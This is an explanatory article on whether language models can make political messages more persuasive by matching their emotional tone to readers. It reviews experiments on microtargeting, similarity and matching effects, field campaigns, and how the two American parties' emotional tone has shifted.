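# Emotional Tailoring of Political Messages by Language Models

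## What emotional tailoring is and how its effect is measured

Emotional tailoring means writing a message in the emotional tone that the writer expects to suit a particular reader or group. Politicians have always done some of this, and few candidates address a union hall and a chamber of commerce in the same tone. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do it in writing for any number of readers. This has raised the worry that campaigns, governments or anonymous groups could shift opinion by sending each reader a message that sounds as if it came from the reader's own side. The idea rests on the old observation that people listen more readily to someone who seems like them. Testing whether it works is difficult mainly because researchers must separate the effect of the tone from the effect of everything else in the message.

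### One message in three registers

Suppose a county is about to vote on Measure 12, an invented proposal to replace old water pipes. A neutral leaflet might read:

> Measure 12 would replace the lead pipes that carry water to 4,000 homes in the county. The work would take five years and cost each household about $6 a month. Vote yes on Measure 12.

An angry one:

> Four thousand homes in this county still get their water through lead pipes. That is a disgrace, and we are sick of waiting. Measure 12 would replace those pipes within five years, for about $6 a month per household. There is no excuse for voting anything but yes.

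And a hopeful one:

> Picture this county five years from now, with new water pipes running to the 4,000 homes that have lead ones today. Measure 12 can take us there for about $6 a month per household. Let's build it together. Vote yes.

All three take the same position and give the same facts, but they differ in emotional register. Register is the mix and strength of the emotions a text expresses, such as anger, fear, pride or hope. It doesn't determine what readers feel, since the angry leaflet may leave one person furious about the pipes and another annoyed at the leaflet.

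A writer could also change the position (vote no) or the content (add what lead does to children). Moral framing is different from both, and refers to the value the argument appeals to. One leaflet could argue that poorer streets should not have worse water than richer ones, and another that a county has a duty to hand on what earlier generations built. Either leaflet could be angry or hopeful. Arguing from values the audience already holds is called moral reframing.

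These distinctions are less clear in practice. Anger tends to involve blaming someone, and the angry leaflet hints that somebody has been stalling, which the neutral one does not. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests whether language models show human-like emotional biases, uses angry and sad appeals for the same core policy, but the angry versions focus on fraud, padded invoices and diverted funds. If such an appeal persuades people, the reason may be the allegation of fraud rather than the anger.

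Some emotions are also harder to remove than others. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down sensational text. Replacing words like "outrage" with words like "reported" lowered the average anger score given by an automatic classifier from 0.34 to 0.24. The fear score barely changed, because the fear came from the wars and disasters the texts described.

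A language model can change an argument's emotional tone while keeping its content almost the same. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite arguments, many of them from British and German parliamentary debates, to evoke more or less emotion. Raters compared 50 of the rewrites with their originals and scored their similarity at 4.5 out of 5 on average. A score of 5 meant identical content in a different tone, and 4 meant the same claims with minor differences.

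### Choosing a message and writing one

Targeting is choosing which ready-made message each person or group receives. Tailoring is writing or rewriting the message itself for them. A campaign that prints the three leaflets above and mails the angry one to one party's voters and the hopeful one to the other's is targeting. A campaign that has a model rewrite the leaflet for each recipient is tailoring. (Health researchers draw the line elsewhere. For Niederdeppe, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment*, targeting means creating messages for subgroups and tailoring means individualising them, so a leaflet written for older smokers counts as targeted in their vocabulary and as tailored to a group in the one used for politics here.)

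Tailoring a message to an individual requires data about that person, while tailoring to a group requires only a guess about the group. Microtargeting usually means targeting or tailoring that uses several pieces of data about an individual. In *Does political microtargeting with large language models offer persuasive returns?*, Hackenburg and Margetts give the example of a 28-year-old liberal woman with a degree and no religion, who would get a very different message than a 61-year-old religious conservative man who left education after high school. Definitions of microtargeting usually don't separate tone from substance. For example, *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (2024) describes tailoring "the language or content" of messages. Most experiments don't separate them either, which makes it hard to tell what effect tone has.

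Language models have made it much cheaper to write political messages for individual people. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built software that did this in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. Participants reported ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion and party. The program inserted some of these facts into a fixed request to GPT-4, OpenAI's best public model at the time, which wrote each person an argument of about 200 words while they waited. A copywriter would need hours to write each new version, but the program only has to change the facts in the request, at almost no cost. Delivering the messages still costs money, because someone has to buy advertising space or own a mailing list.

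The sender may not need a database of voters. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which language models inferred political preferences from as little as a single tweet. But it is much harder to learn which tone will persuade someone than to learn that they lean left.

### Measuring a persuasive effect

To measure the effect of the neutral leaflet, a researcher might recruit 4,000 voters and randomly assign half of them to read it, while the other half, the control group, reads nothing. Everyone then rates their support for Measure 12 on a scale from 0 to 100. Because assignment was random, the two groups should have started with the same opinions on average, so a gap afterwards comes from the leaflet or from luck. The persuasive effect is the gap between the two averages. If the control group averages 50 and the readers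 average 56, the effect is 6 points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition in experiments with 76,977 British adults.

Some experiments try to move some participants towards a view and others away from it. Researchers then reverse the scale for the second group, so that a positive number always means movement in the intended direction. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) does this by subtracting the participant's answer from 100 when the model argued for a lower answer.

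Percentage points and percentages are easy to confuse. In the GPT-4 experiment, messages against stronger digital privacy rights raised support for that stance by 6 to 8 percentage points. Hackenburg and Margetts also describe a single message as raising support by nearly 50 percent. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds far more alarming because it measures the increase relative to initial support, which was low.

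When studies use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations, which measure how widely answers spread around the average. If answers about Measure 12 have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 6 points is 0.24 standard deviations. For a sense of what counts as a large effect in politics, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research in which campaign advertisements moved a candidate's favourability by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale.

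A 95% confidence interval shows the uncertainty that chance adds to an estimated effect. It is a range calculated so that, if the experiment were repeated many times, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. When the range includes zero, researchers cannot rule out that the message had no effect.

### The tailoring increment

None of this yet says anything about tailoring. For that, the experiment needs a third group, which reads a tailored leaflet:

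| Group | Average support (0–100) | Effect against control |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no leaflet | 50 | – |
| Generic leaflet | 56 | 6 |
| Tailored leaflet | 57 | 7 |

The tailoring increment is the extra effect of a tailored message over an equally well-written generic one. If a tailored AI message shifts opinion by 7 points and a generic one shifts it by 6, the increment is 1 point. A headline could truthfully report the 7-point shift, but that figure measures whether AI-written propaganda works at all, not how much tailoring adds. The generic message has to be equally well written because a careless one would make tailoring look more effective than it is.

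The increment is also much harder to measure. With 2,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25, the confidence interval for a difference between two groups is about 1.5 points either side of the estimate. The total effect of 7 points is then clearly above zero (5.5 to 8.5), but the increment could be between −0.5 and 2.5. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points, each group needs roughly $15.7 \times (\sigma/\delta)^2$ people, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. That is about 270 people per group for a 6-point effect and about 9,800 for a 1-point increment. Many studies of tailoring are too small to detect an increment of plausible size.

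In the GPT-4 experiment, the generic message moved opinion by 6.20 points and the correctly tailored one by 4.83, a difference of −1.37 points that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval, calculated from the reported p-value of 0.226, runs from about −3.6 to just under +1, so the data are consistent with a small benefit from tailoring but not a large one. Hackenburg and Margetts also included a group whose messages GPT-4 had tailored to the wrong attributes, and these moved opinion by 3.12 points. Comparing right with wrong tailoring tests for a matching effect, a gain in persuasion when a message fits its reader. It does not test whether tailored messages persuade more than the generic message, which a campaign could always send instead. A study without a generic message can therefore find a matching effect even when tailoring would give a campaign no advantage.

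Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) say in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that one null result, with one model and one style of request, does not settle the matter. In the larger British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues did find that personalising conversations increased their effect, by 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), compared with total effects of roughly 8 to 12 points for the strongest models. Neither project isolated the effect of tone. GPT-4 was instructed to use the reader's attributes to choose arguments, tone and style all at once, so even a clear gain could have come from better-chosen arguments.

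### Why ratings are weaker evidence

A cheaper method is to show people a message and ask how persuasive it is. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) used these ratings to compare political advertisements matched to readers' personalities with unmatched ones. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) call such ratings a proxy, because a reader can find a message very persuasive in principle without changing their opinion.

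People who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it afterwards, but this is weak evidence that higher-rated messages are more persuasive. The angry leaflet could score 4.1 out of 5 and the neutral one 3.8, while average support ended at 55 among those who read the angry leaflet and 56 among those who read the neutral one. Within each group, the readers who gave higher ratings might still be the stronger supporters.

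Opinion change is a proxy for behaviour, but it seems to be a decent one for comparing messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) drew on 317 studies and found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

One of the cleanest tests of emotional tone uses a measure close to ratings, so it shares some of their weakness. Chen and Eger showed people two arguments for the same side, one emotional and one not, and asked which was more convincing. They then swapped in versions that GPT-4o had made more or less emotional and checked whether the ranking changed. It stayed the same in 54 to 62 percent of cases. In parliamentary debates, added emotion helped more often than it hurt, by about 8 percentage points. In a set of German arguments on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt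 more often than it helped (30 percent against 14). The test varied only the strength of emotion, not the type, such as anger or hope, and did not match the tone to the reader. It therefore provides evidence about emotional writing in general, but only indirect evidence about emotional tailoring.

### What the worry assumes

The worry about emotional tailoring bundles together several claims, and people often offer evidence for one of them as if it covered the rest.

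- Models can produce the right register. Making text more emotional is easy enough: in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025), raters found rewritten arguments more emotionally appealing than the originals for 30 of 32 combinations of model and technique, though the raters agreed only weakly with one another. Sounding like a particular party's supporters, and not like a caricature of them, is a harder task.
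- Readers respond to it, meaning that the tone produces a positive tailoring increment. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found customised messages not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Their customisation was not a test of tone alone.
- The effect survives outside the laboratory. Participants in a survey read what the researcher puts in front of them, while voters scroll past, hear the other side and forget. Niederdeppe and colleagues warn that effects in contrived settings may not carry over to campaigns at scale. One field experiment bears its result in its title: *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).
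- Readers cannot detect the tailoring, or cannot discount it when they do. These can come apart. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, put warning pop-ups on personality-tailored political advertisements, and the advertisements kept an edge over untailored ones. Tailoring could shift opinions even if every reader noticed it, so this claim matters most to the argument over whether the practice is manipulative.

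## Similarity and emotion when people persuade people

The idea that readers respond to a tone like their own comes from research on human persuaders, most of it done before machines could write leaflets. That research suggests emotional tailoring could work through two effects. In the similarity effect, people tend to give more weight to someone who seems like them. In the matching effect, a message can become more persuasive by fitting a reader's traits, values or mood. An angry leaflet about lead pipes might benefit from both, since an angry reader may see the writer as similar to them and may also find angry arguments more plausible. But almost none of the experiments varied tone alone, and some tested something quite different.

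### Seeming like the reader

In 1965 the psychologist Timothy Brock published *Communicator-Recipient Similarity and Decision Change*, a field experiment in a paint shop. After a customer had chosen a paint, a salesman recommended another one at a different price. He mentioned that he had recently used it himself, either for a job about the size of the customer's or for one that took twenty times as much paint. Customers switched more often when the salesman's job resembled theirs, even though the man with the bigger job could claim more experience. (The salesmen necessarily knew which story they were telling, so they may have told one of them better.)

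Similarity may have this effect because people like those who resemble them and find it hard to turn down someone they like. Or they may trust such people more, because they assume that a person with the same needs has run into the same problems. A third possibility is that they read the resemblance as a sign of shared group membership and take the other person's view as a guide to what people like themselves think. If liking explains the effect, even a trivial similarity should help, but if trust explains it, the similarity has to bear on the decision. It did for Brock's customers, since someone who has just painted one bedroom knows what that job is like.

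Simons, Berkowitz and Moyer concluded in their 1970 review, *Similarity, Credibility, and Attitude Change*, that similarity has no uniform effect on persuasion. It helps mainly when the listener sees it as relevant to the topic. A difference can help more if it suggests competence, as when a doctor knows more medicine than the patient.

Even trivial similarities can make people more likely to agree to a request. In *What a Coincidence!* (2004), Burger and colleagues led students to believe that they shared a birthday with another participant, who was secretly working for the researchers. That person later asked them to read an eight-page essay and write a page of comments on it. About 62 percent agreed, compared with 34 percent of students who had discovered no coincidence. In another experiment, students were told that they and the other person had the same type of fingerprint. Of those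 who believed the type was rare, 82 percent agreed, compared with 55 percent of those who believed it was common and 48 percent of students who heard nothing about fingerprints.

These differences are large, but the samples are small. With fewer than 40 students in each birthday group, the 95% confidence interval for the 28-point gap runs from about 6 to 50 points. The students were also doing a favour for someone standing in front of them, which is quite different from changing their minds about a policy. If the fingerprint result generalises, partisan tone may not help much, because tens of millions of people share a party's way of talking, and a common similarity barely helped.

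A shared emotional tone is more relevant to the message than a shared birthday. A reader who is furious about the pipes and opens a furious leaflet learns that the writer reacts the same way to the issue under discussion, which is a relevant similarity by the standard of the 1970 review. But tone is easy to fake, and a reader who suspects the writer of faking it has no reason to trust the writer any more than before.

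Similarities that a campaign could look up in a database seem to help only a little. *Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier reviews of health messages matched to people's demographics or health beliefs. The average effects ranged from r = .06 to r = .10, where r is a correlation and 0 means that matching made no difference. That is about 3 to 5 points on a 0–100 scale, assuming two groups of equal size and the same standard deviation as for Measure 12, 25 points.

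### Fitting a mood or a value

*Discrete Emotions and Persuasion* (DeSteno and colleagues, 2004) probably reports the experiments closest to emotional tailoring. The researchers made participants sad or angry, then gave them an argument for a tax increase. One version emphasized saddening consequences of not raising taxes, and the other emphasized infuriating ones. The argument was more persuasive when its emotion matched the participant's.

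DeSteno and colleagues traced this to expectations. Sad people overestimate how likely sad events are, and angry people overestimate how likely events that would anger them are. A sad reader therefore thinks a sad outcome is more likely when a message warns of one, and finds the argument built on that warning stronger. If this is right, the effect depends on what the message predicts as well as how it sounds. Rewriting the Measure 12 leaflet in an angrier voice, with the same facts, might not produce the effect.

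Matching messages to mood is also difficult in practice. The researchers knew the participants' mood because they had just created it, but a campaign that mails an angry leaflet to one party's voters can only guess that they will be angry about its subject on the day they open it. Other researchers match messages to something more stable. *Brain and Behavior in Persuasion* deals with people's lasting preference for emotional or factual content, and suggests, for example, promoting exercise to one group through how good it feels and to the other through statistics. This is easier to plan, but knowing that a reader likes emotional arguments does not tell a writer whether to use anger or hope.

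Moral reframing fits the argument to the reader's values instead. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer developed the theory in *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015) and other work. It starts from the observation that people on the left and right tend to justify their politics by different values. Researchers often sort these values into five moral foundations, which *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* lists as loyalty, care, fairness, purity and authority. Liberals tend to stress care and fairness, and conservatives give more weight than liberals do to the other three. A fairness argument for a liberal policy may therefore fail to persuade a conservative, while a loyalty argument for the same policy might succeed.

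Feinberg and Willer found this pattern in both directions. Conservatives became more favourable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples are proud and patriotic Americans, and liberals became more favourable to military spending after reading an argument based on fairness. But when asked to persuade the other side, most participants appealed to their own side's values.

A patriotic case for same-sex marriage probably also sounds prouder than one about equal rights. Some of the benefit could therefore come from tone, but these experiments cannot separate the effect of tone from the effect of changing the argument.

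### What 702 tests of matching found

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues statistically pooled experiments on all kinds of motivational matching, which means fitting messages to people's goals, needs, values or personality. Moral reframing is one type. Their meta-analysis covers 702 tests with 206,482 participants. They counted only attitudes, intentions and behaviour, not people's opinions of the messages, so the usual objection to persuasiveness ratings does not apply.

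On average, matching improved persuasion by r = .20 (confidence interval .18 to .22), or about 10 points under the Measure 12 assumptions. How large it looked depended on what the matched message was up against:

| Comparison message | Average advantage of the matched message (r) | Rough equivalent on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the reader's motivations | .30 | 16 points |
| Irrelevant to the reader's motivations | .19 | 10 points |
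| Several appeals mixed together | .17 | 9 points |
| Generic | .17 | 9 points |

The last row is the closest to a measure of how much tailoring adds, and its 9 points is far more than either the GPT-4 experiment or the British chatbot experiments found for personalised political messages.

The kinds of experiments in the meta-analysis probably explain some of this discrepancy. About 64 percent of the studies used college or university students. Effects were larger for consumer products than for health and for short messages than for long ones, and they declined substantially over time. Partisans reading about a policy they already have views on are probably harder to persuade than students reading two sentences about a product.

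The way a study established people's motivations also mattered. Where researchers created the motivation themselves, as DeSteno and colleagues did with mood, the average effect was r = .22. Where they measured it, the effect was .17, and where they inferred it from something like group membership, .14. Writing in a party's tone for that party's voters relies on inference, so it belongs with the smallest of these numbers. (The difference between .17 and .14 was not statistically significant.)

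Publication bias could also inflate the average, since journals prefer positive results. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues looked for it in several ways and found little. Unpublished dissertations reported effects about as large as journal articles did. Of 152 tests for various sources of bias, 32 were significant, but 18 of those pointed to inflated effects and 14 to deflated ones. The exception was results in which two kinds of people each responded better to their own kind of message. Many of these only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance, a pattern that selective reporting tends to produce. Researchers usually treat such results as their main evidence for matching, so there is some reason to discount that evidence.

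The spread of matching effects matters at least as much as their average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about half of matching effects are .20 or higher and about one in ten is −.20 or lower, meaning that matching backfires by at least as much as it usually helps. They are highly confident that the average effect is positive, but only moderately confident that any particular new attempt will work.

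This unpredictability is common in persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story or mention the other side's arguments. The better option's advantage was typically about r = .10, and a new study could plausibly find the opposite. Results remained unpredictable even when the conditions were specified in advance. A campaign can therefore reasonably believe that matching works on average and still have little idea whether it will work for a particular leaflet.

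All of this evidence concerns motivations, and emotional tone is not a motivation. The meta-analysis makes it plausible that fitting a message to its reader can help, but 9 points is almost certainly too high a forecast for two leaflets that differ only in tone.

### The cost of guessing wrong

A tailored message may persuade better than a mismatched one because the fit attracts readers or because the mismatch repels them. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) set out to separate these effects in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*

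Researchers showed 1,101 American adults one of three advertisements for an invented nonprofit that aimed to reduce crime and improve relations between police and residents. The liberal version featured services such as education for people with criminal records, and the conservative version featured neighbourhood watch groups. Both also described the organisation's goals in openly political terms. In the neutral version, the organisation met community leaders to design local programmes.

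Mismatched advertisements harmed attitudes to the organisation far more than matched ones improved them. For a moderate liberal, the liberal advertisement improved attitudes by 0.07 standard deviations over the neutral one, while the conservative advertisement lowered them by 1.05. Matching clearly improved attitudes only among people near the ends of the political scale. People in the exact middle preferred the neutral advertisement to both partisan ones (by 0.26 standard deviations over the liberal version and 0.50 over the conservative). A mismatched advertisement also made people more willing to work against the organisation, for instance by discouraging a friend from volunteering, while a matched one had no significant effect on this.

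These numbers imply a demanding standard of accuracy. Suppose a campaign believes that a group of readers are moderate liberals, and is right with probability $p$. Suppose also that sending a moderate liberal the wrong partisan version costs 1.05, as it did here, and that errors about other readers cost about the same. Tailoring then beats the neutral message only if

$$0.07p > 1.05(1-p),$$

which requires $p$ above about 0.94. The campaign has to guess right more than 15 times out of 16 just to break even. Strong liberals are a better bet. Matching never gained more than 0.5 standard deviations with them and mismatching cost more than 1, so the campaign has to be right at least two times in three. Inferring someone's politics from a single tweet may be good enough for the second group and is unlikely to be good enough for the first.

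Emotional tailoring may be less risky than this, because the advertisements differed in what the organisation did, and some liberals presumably just dislike neighbourhood watch groups. A message should do less damage when people dislike only its tone than when they dislike the policy itself.

### Converting, strengthening and prompting action

An emotional campaign for Measure 12 might convert people who planned to vote no. It could also succeed by strengthening the support of people already leaning towards yes, or by getting committed supporters to vote, donate or forward the leaflet. Any of these effects could decide a close election, but a study that measures one provides very little evidence about the others.

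Political psychologists expect different emotions to suit different purposes. Ted Brader, a political scientist who has studied emotion in American campaign advertisements, explains in the Maclean's article *The science of attack ads* that fear makes people pay attention and rely less on partisan habit, while enthusiasm reaffirms a choice they have already made. By this account, a campaign would use fear on opponents and enthusiasm on its own supporters. The research summarised in Political Science Now's *Feeling the 2020 Election* links anger most closely to action. Anxious people look for more information and enthusiastic people do low-effort things like putting up a yard sign, while angry people are more likely to vote, protest or give money.

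Anger may change policy views as well. In *Emotions and Policy Views*, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) showed Americans videos about California wildfires. One, meant to frighten, showed people trapped by the flames. Another, meant to anger, added that the power company PG&E had failed to replace worn equipment and that the government had been lenient with it. The angry video increased support for climate policies such as carbon taxes, and made people more willing to eat less meat or fly less. The frightening one had no significant effect on any of these, which doesn't fit well with the idea that fear is the emotion that makes people open to changing their minds. But only the angry video contained an accusation, so the anger itself may not explain the difference.

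In an earlier experiment with 3,800 people during the 2024 presidential campaign, the same team asked about policies that had little to do with the video participants watched. An upsetting film about wildfires, corruption and corporate greed raised support for trade protection and tighter immigration rules, but also for redistribution. No American party's traditional platform combines these policies, so a campaign that only upsets people cannot count on shifting opinion toward its own positions. Films of peaceful landscapes had little effect on policy preferences.

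The strength of emotional appeals also varies with the emotion and the setting. Charities often use guilt, and *When guilt works* gives its average effect across earlier studies as 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28), which would be about 5 points for Measure 12. None of these figures measures the effect of matching, because everyone in a condition got the same emotion regardless of their politics.

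### Emotional advertisements and a party's own side

In *Emotional Campaigning in Politics*, Grüning and Schubert (2022) tested whether emotional messages work better on people who already support the sender. They chose eight real advertisements from the 2018 US midterm elections, four heart-warming and four attacks, with equal numbers from each party. In the week before the election, 146 Americans who identified with a party watched all eight. After each one, they reported how moved or angry they felt, and whether they would vote for the candidate, give money or try to persuade someone else.

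Viewers found heart-warming advertisements more moving when they came from their own party. Attacks by their own party made them angrier at the target, and attacks by the other party made them angrier at the politician who sponsored the advertisement. People who felt more moved, or angrier at the target, also expressed more support for the sponsor. The association between feeling moved and increased support was stronger among viewers who already preferred the sponsor's party.

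Grüning and Schubert conclude that such advertisements mostly energise existing supporters and win over few opponents. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, though it may well be true. They had no control group and did not measure support beforehand, so their results cannot show how much the advertisements changed anyone's support. Democrats presumably wanted Democratic candidates to win before they saw the advertisements. The sample included only 41 Republicans, whose emotional reactions to the two parties' advertisements did not differ significantly. Grüning and Schubert also picked the advertisements by hand for their emotional intensity, and say that the results do not generalise to emotional advertising as a whole. An earlier study of the 2016 election, which they set out to replicate, had found no sign that being moved was more effective among the sponsor's own supporters.

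Viewers guessed wrong about which party had made an attack advertisement in more than a quarter of cases. When Grüning and Schubert reran the analysis using the party that viewers believed was responsible, they found much the same pattern. An advertisement's apparent source may therefore shape the reaction as much as its real one, which matters for tailoring because tone is one of the clues people use to guess the source. However, the viewers' guesses were not random, and someone who likes an advertisement may conclude for that reason that it came from their own side.

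### Heart stickers in a Senate election

Much better evidence on votes comes from the Philippines. Cruz, Labonne and Trebbi (2026), in *Campaigning to a Polarised Electorate*, worked with the opposition Liberal Party during the 2019 Senate election, which many people treated as a referendum on President Rodrigo Duterte. They sorted 195 villages into groups of three similar villages. Within each group, they randomly assigned one village to a policy visit, one to a policy visit with an emotional activity, and one to no visit.

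On a policy visit, party volunteers introduced the party's eight-candidate slate, said what each candidate stood for and left a calendar with the same information. On an emotional visit, they first handed out heart-shaped stickers and invited people to mark happy dates on the calendar, such as birthdays and reunions. They asked people to put a heart on election day too, and to choose candidates whose policies would bring their families more happy moments. They then gave the same policy information as on a policy visit. No village got the emotional appeal without the policy information, so the experiment tests what a positive emotion adds to a policy message.

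A few weeks after the election, 72 percent of people in the visited villages reported having voted for at least one of the eight candidates, compared with 65 percent in villages that were not visited. The visits also raised the average number of votes for the slate from 1.30 to 1.56. People reported their votes on a mock ballot in a sealed envelope, and the village totals matched official results fairly closely.

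The visits seem to have persuaded voters to add opposition candidates without dropping Duterte's allies, whose votes did not fall. This was possible because Filipino voters can choose up to twelve senators and on average use only eight of their votes. In a race where each voter has one vote, the same visits might have achieved less.

Before the election, people who did the emotional activity were slightly more willing than people in the policy-only villages to give the volunteers a phone number (46 percent against 43). They also said they would vote for 0.12 more of the party's candidates, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. In the election, however, people in the emotional villages voted for 0.22 fewer of the candidates than people in the policy-only villages, who averaged 1.68. They had learned just as much about the candidates, so distraction does not explain the difference.

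Cruz and colleagues read this as an emotional boost that faded. Politeness could also explain some of it, because the volunteers who asked people how they planned to vote had just shared a pleasant activity with them, whereas people put their later answers in an envelope. Most laboratory studies of emotional messages measure opinion within minutes, when the stickers still appeared to work.

The result also varied by voter. Before the visits, Cruz and colleagues had asked people to rate a Senate candidate close to Duterte, and used the answers to sort them into three groups:

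| View of Duterte's ally before the visits | Extra votes after a policy visit | Extra votes after a policy visit with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, or did not know him (42% of voters) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Unfavourable (22%) | 0.69 | −0.08 |
| Favourable (35%) | −0.03 | 0.09 |

Voters who disliked Duterte's ally responded strongly to the plain policy visit and not at all to the visit with stickers. If emotional campaigning mainly motivated a party's own supporters, the stickers should have helped most with these voters. Duterte's sympathisers gave the opposition no extra votes after either visit, although they came to think somewhat better of it.

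One possible explanation is that people who opposed a president known for a violent drug war were angry or worried, and a cheerful activity with hearts seemed irrelevant to them. That would be an argument for emotional tailoring. But it is speculation, since nobody measured these voters' emotions, and the group contained only about 320 people across the three kinds of village. The experiment also did not test anger or fear. Both the party's operatives and earlier research suggested that negative emotions would work better, but the researchers ruled them out for ethical reasons.

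### When readers doubt the emotion

Readers often doubt the emotion in a message, but emotional tailoring relies on them taking it at face value. *Emotions on Our Screens* (Andrews, Olson and Krupnikov, 2026) reports six preregistered experiments on how people judge strangers who express feelings about climate change. Nearly 6,400 participants saw simulated news reports, text messages or TikTok posts in which someone expressed fear or sadness, or made the point more neutrally. Participants rated the emotional versions as less authentic and less appropriate.

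Andrews, a political scientist at Cornell University, says in Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* that people tended to see the emotion as manipulative. A visible sad face made them more sceptical than text alone. The effect persisted when people agreed with the speaker's politics, and posts by a climate sceptic produced the same pattern. Seeing other people's political feelings did not increase empathy either, according to University of Michigan's *Dr. Yanna Krupnikov published new monograph*.

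That headline about stoic arguments overstates what the experiments found. Participants who saw an emotional post thought less of the person who posted it, but they were no less worried about climate change than the others. The experiments therefore do not show that calm posts change more minds. The lower opinion of the person still matters for a campaign, because a candidate who seems insincere has a problem even if nobody turns against the policy.

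The finding counts most against the similarity argument. If sharing an emotion made speakers seem more like their audience, people on the same side should have been much more forgiving, and they were not. Fear and sadness may be a special case, though. Anger is more common in politics, and angry speakers seek less sympathy, so readers may not find anger as suspicious. Algan and colleagues found that tweets from official Democratic and Republican accounts got 37 percent more retweets when they expressed anger than when they were neutral. People who retweet a party are mostly on its side already, so the anger seems to have prompted them to take an action that requires very little effort.

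Another traditional reason for campaigns to hold back on emotion is that they cannot choose who hears a speech. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Firing Up the Base Can Backfire in Political Campaigns* describes research by the economist Camilo García-Jimeno and the marketing professor Pinar Yildirim, which found that speeches that fire up loyal supporters can put off undecided voters when the media cover them widely. A leaflet written for one reader largely avoids this problem because the people it would annoy never see it. An angry version might get more of its intended readers to vote or donate than a neutral one, even if it persuades them no better.

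## Whether models can reproduce a party's emotional tone

To write a leaflet that matches a party's emotional tone, the writer has to know what that tone is. This is difficult for American parties because politicians and voters of the same party differ in tone, and the tone of both groups changes over time. A model that has learned how Republicans sounded in 2020 may be wrong about how they sound now.

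### How the two parties sound

For *Rage on the Record* (2026), Maggie Macdonald, Whitney Hua and Annelise Russell used software to search more than 2.2 million official tweets by members of Congress for anger, outrage and indignation. Dolan (2026), in *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds*, reports that both parties used anger but that Democrats accounted for most of the increase. Russell called the gap between the parties modest, since politicians of all kinds use anger to get attention online, and warned against assuming that members of Congress sound the same on other platforms.

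Fear shows a different pattern. Scott and McDonald (2022), in *Who candidates are influences the emotional appeals they can make*, counted emotional words in speeches from the presidential primaries of 2000 to 2020. In a primary, candidates speak mainly to their own party's voters, so these speeches should be a good guide to the tone each party prefers. Republicans used more fear than Democrats did. The parties used about the same amount of disgust, although Scott and McDonald had expected Republicans to use more of that too. Women used more joy than men and no less anger, so the right tone may depend on the candidate as well as the party. (Counting words is a blunt method. A candidate who says "we have nothing to fear" gets credit for a fear word.)

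Republican voters may be angrier than Democratic voters, but the evidence here comes from unusually devoted partisans. An early draft by Algan and colleagues covered the 762 people who most often retweeted the parties' official accounts. Among them, anger had come to make up nearly 90 percent of emotional tweets on the Republican side and 70 percent on the Democratic side. When Algan and colleagues later used a broader sample, anger was the dominant emotion whatever a user's politics, and it was most pronounced at the two extremes.

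Someone could use tweets to argue that either party is the angry one. When a model tailors a leaflet, it matters whether the leaflet should sound like a party's candidate or like one of its voters.

### Anger and control of the White House

Russell told Dolan that Democrats have had plenty to be mad about over the last decade. Donald Trump was president for much of that time, so Democrats in Congress may have been angry mainly because they were out of power.

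There is good evidence that a party's emotional tone changes as it gains or loses power. *Affective Representation in Congress* (2026) found that the tone of congressional email newsletters depended more on whether a member belonged to the president's party than on holding the majority or passing legislation. Algan and colleagues also found that politicians' anger rises and falls with shifts in political power, whereas citizens' anger rose and has not come back down. Pew Research Center's *Taking Sides on Facebook* reports that opposition in Democratic legislators' posts rose sharply after Trump's election in 2016. They expressed opposition nearly five times as much under Trump as in Barack Obama's last two years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook attacks on Trump by Democrats up 450%*, though a post can oppose the president without sounding angry.

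Being out of power does not fully explain a party's anger. Angry tweets from Congress were already becoming more common before Trump took office. In the House campaigns covered by *Not ready to make nice* (2024), women used more angry words than men across four elections, most notably among Democrats. One of those elections was in 2022, when a Democrat was president but the party had reason to be angry because the Supreme Court had just overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights.

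Despite these swings, the general trend is upwards. *The Rise of Anger* (2026), a later version of the project by Algan and colleagues, reports that between 2013 and 2025 angry sentences increased by 35 percent in voters' tweets about policy and by 72 percent in tweets by members of Congress. *Measuring Partisanship and Representation* (2025), which covers about 7 million tweets, Facebook posts and newsletters, reports that congressional messages became more partisan and more negative between 2009 and 2022.

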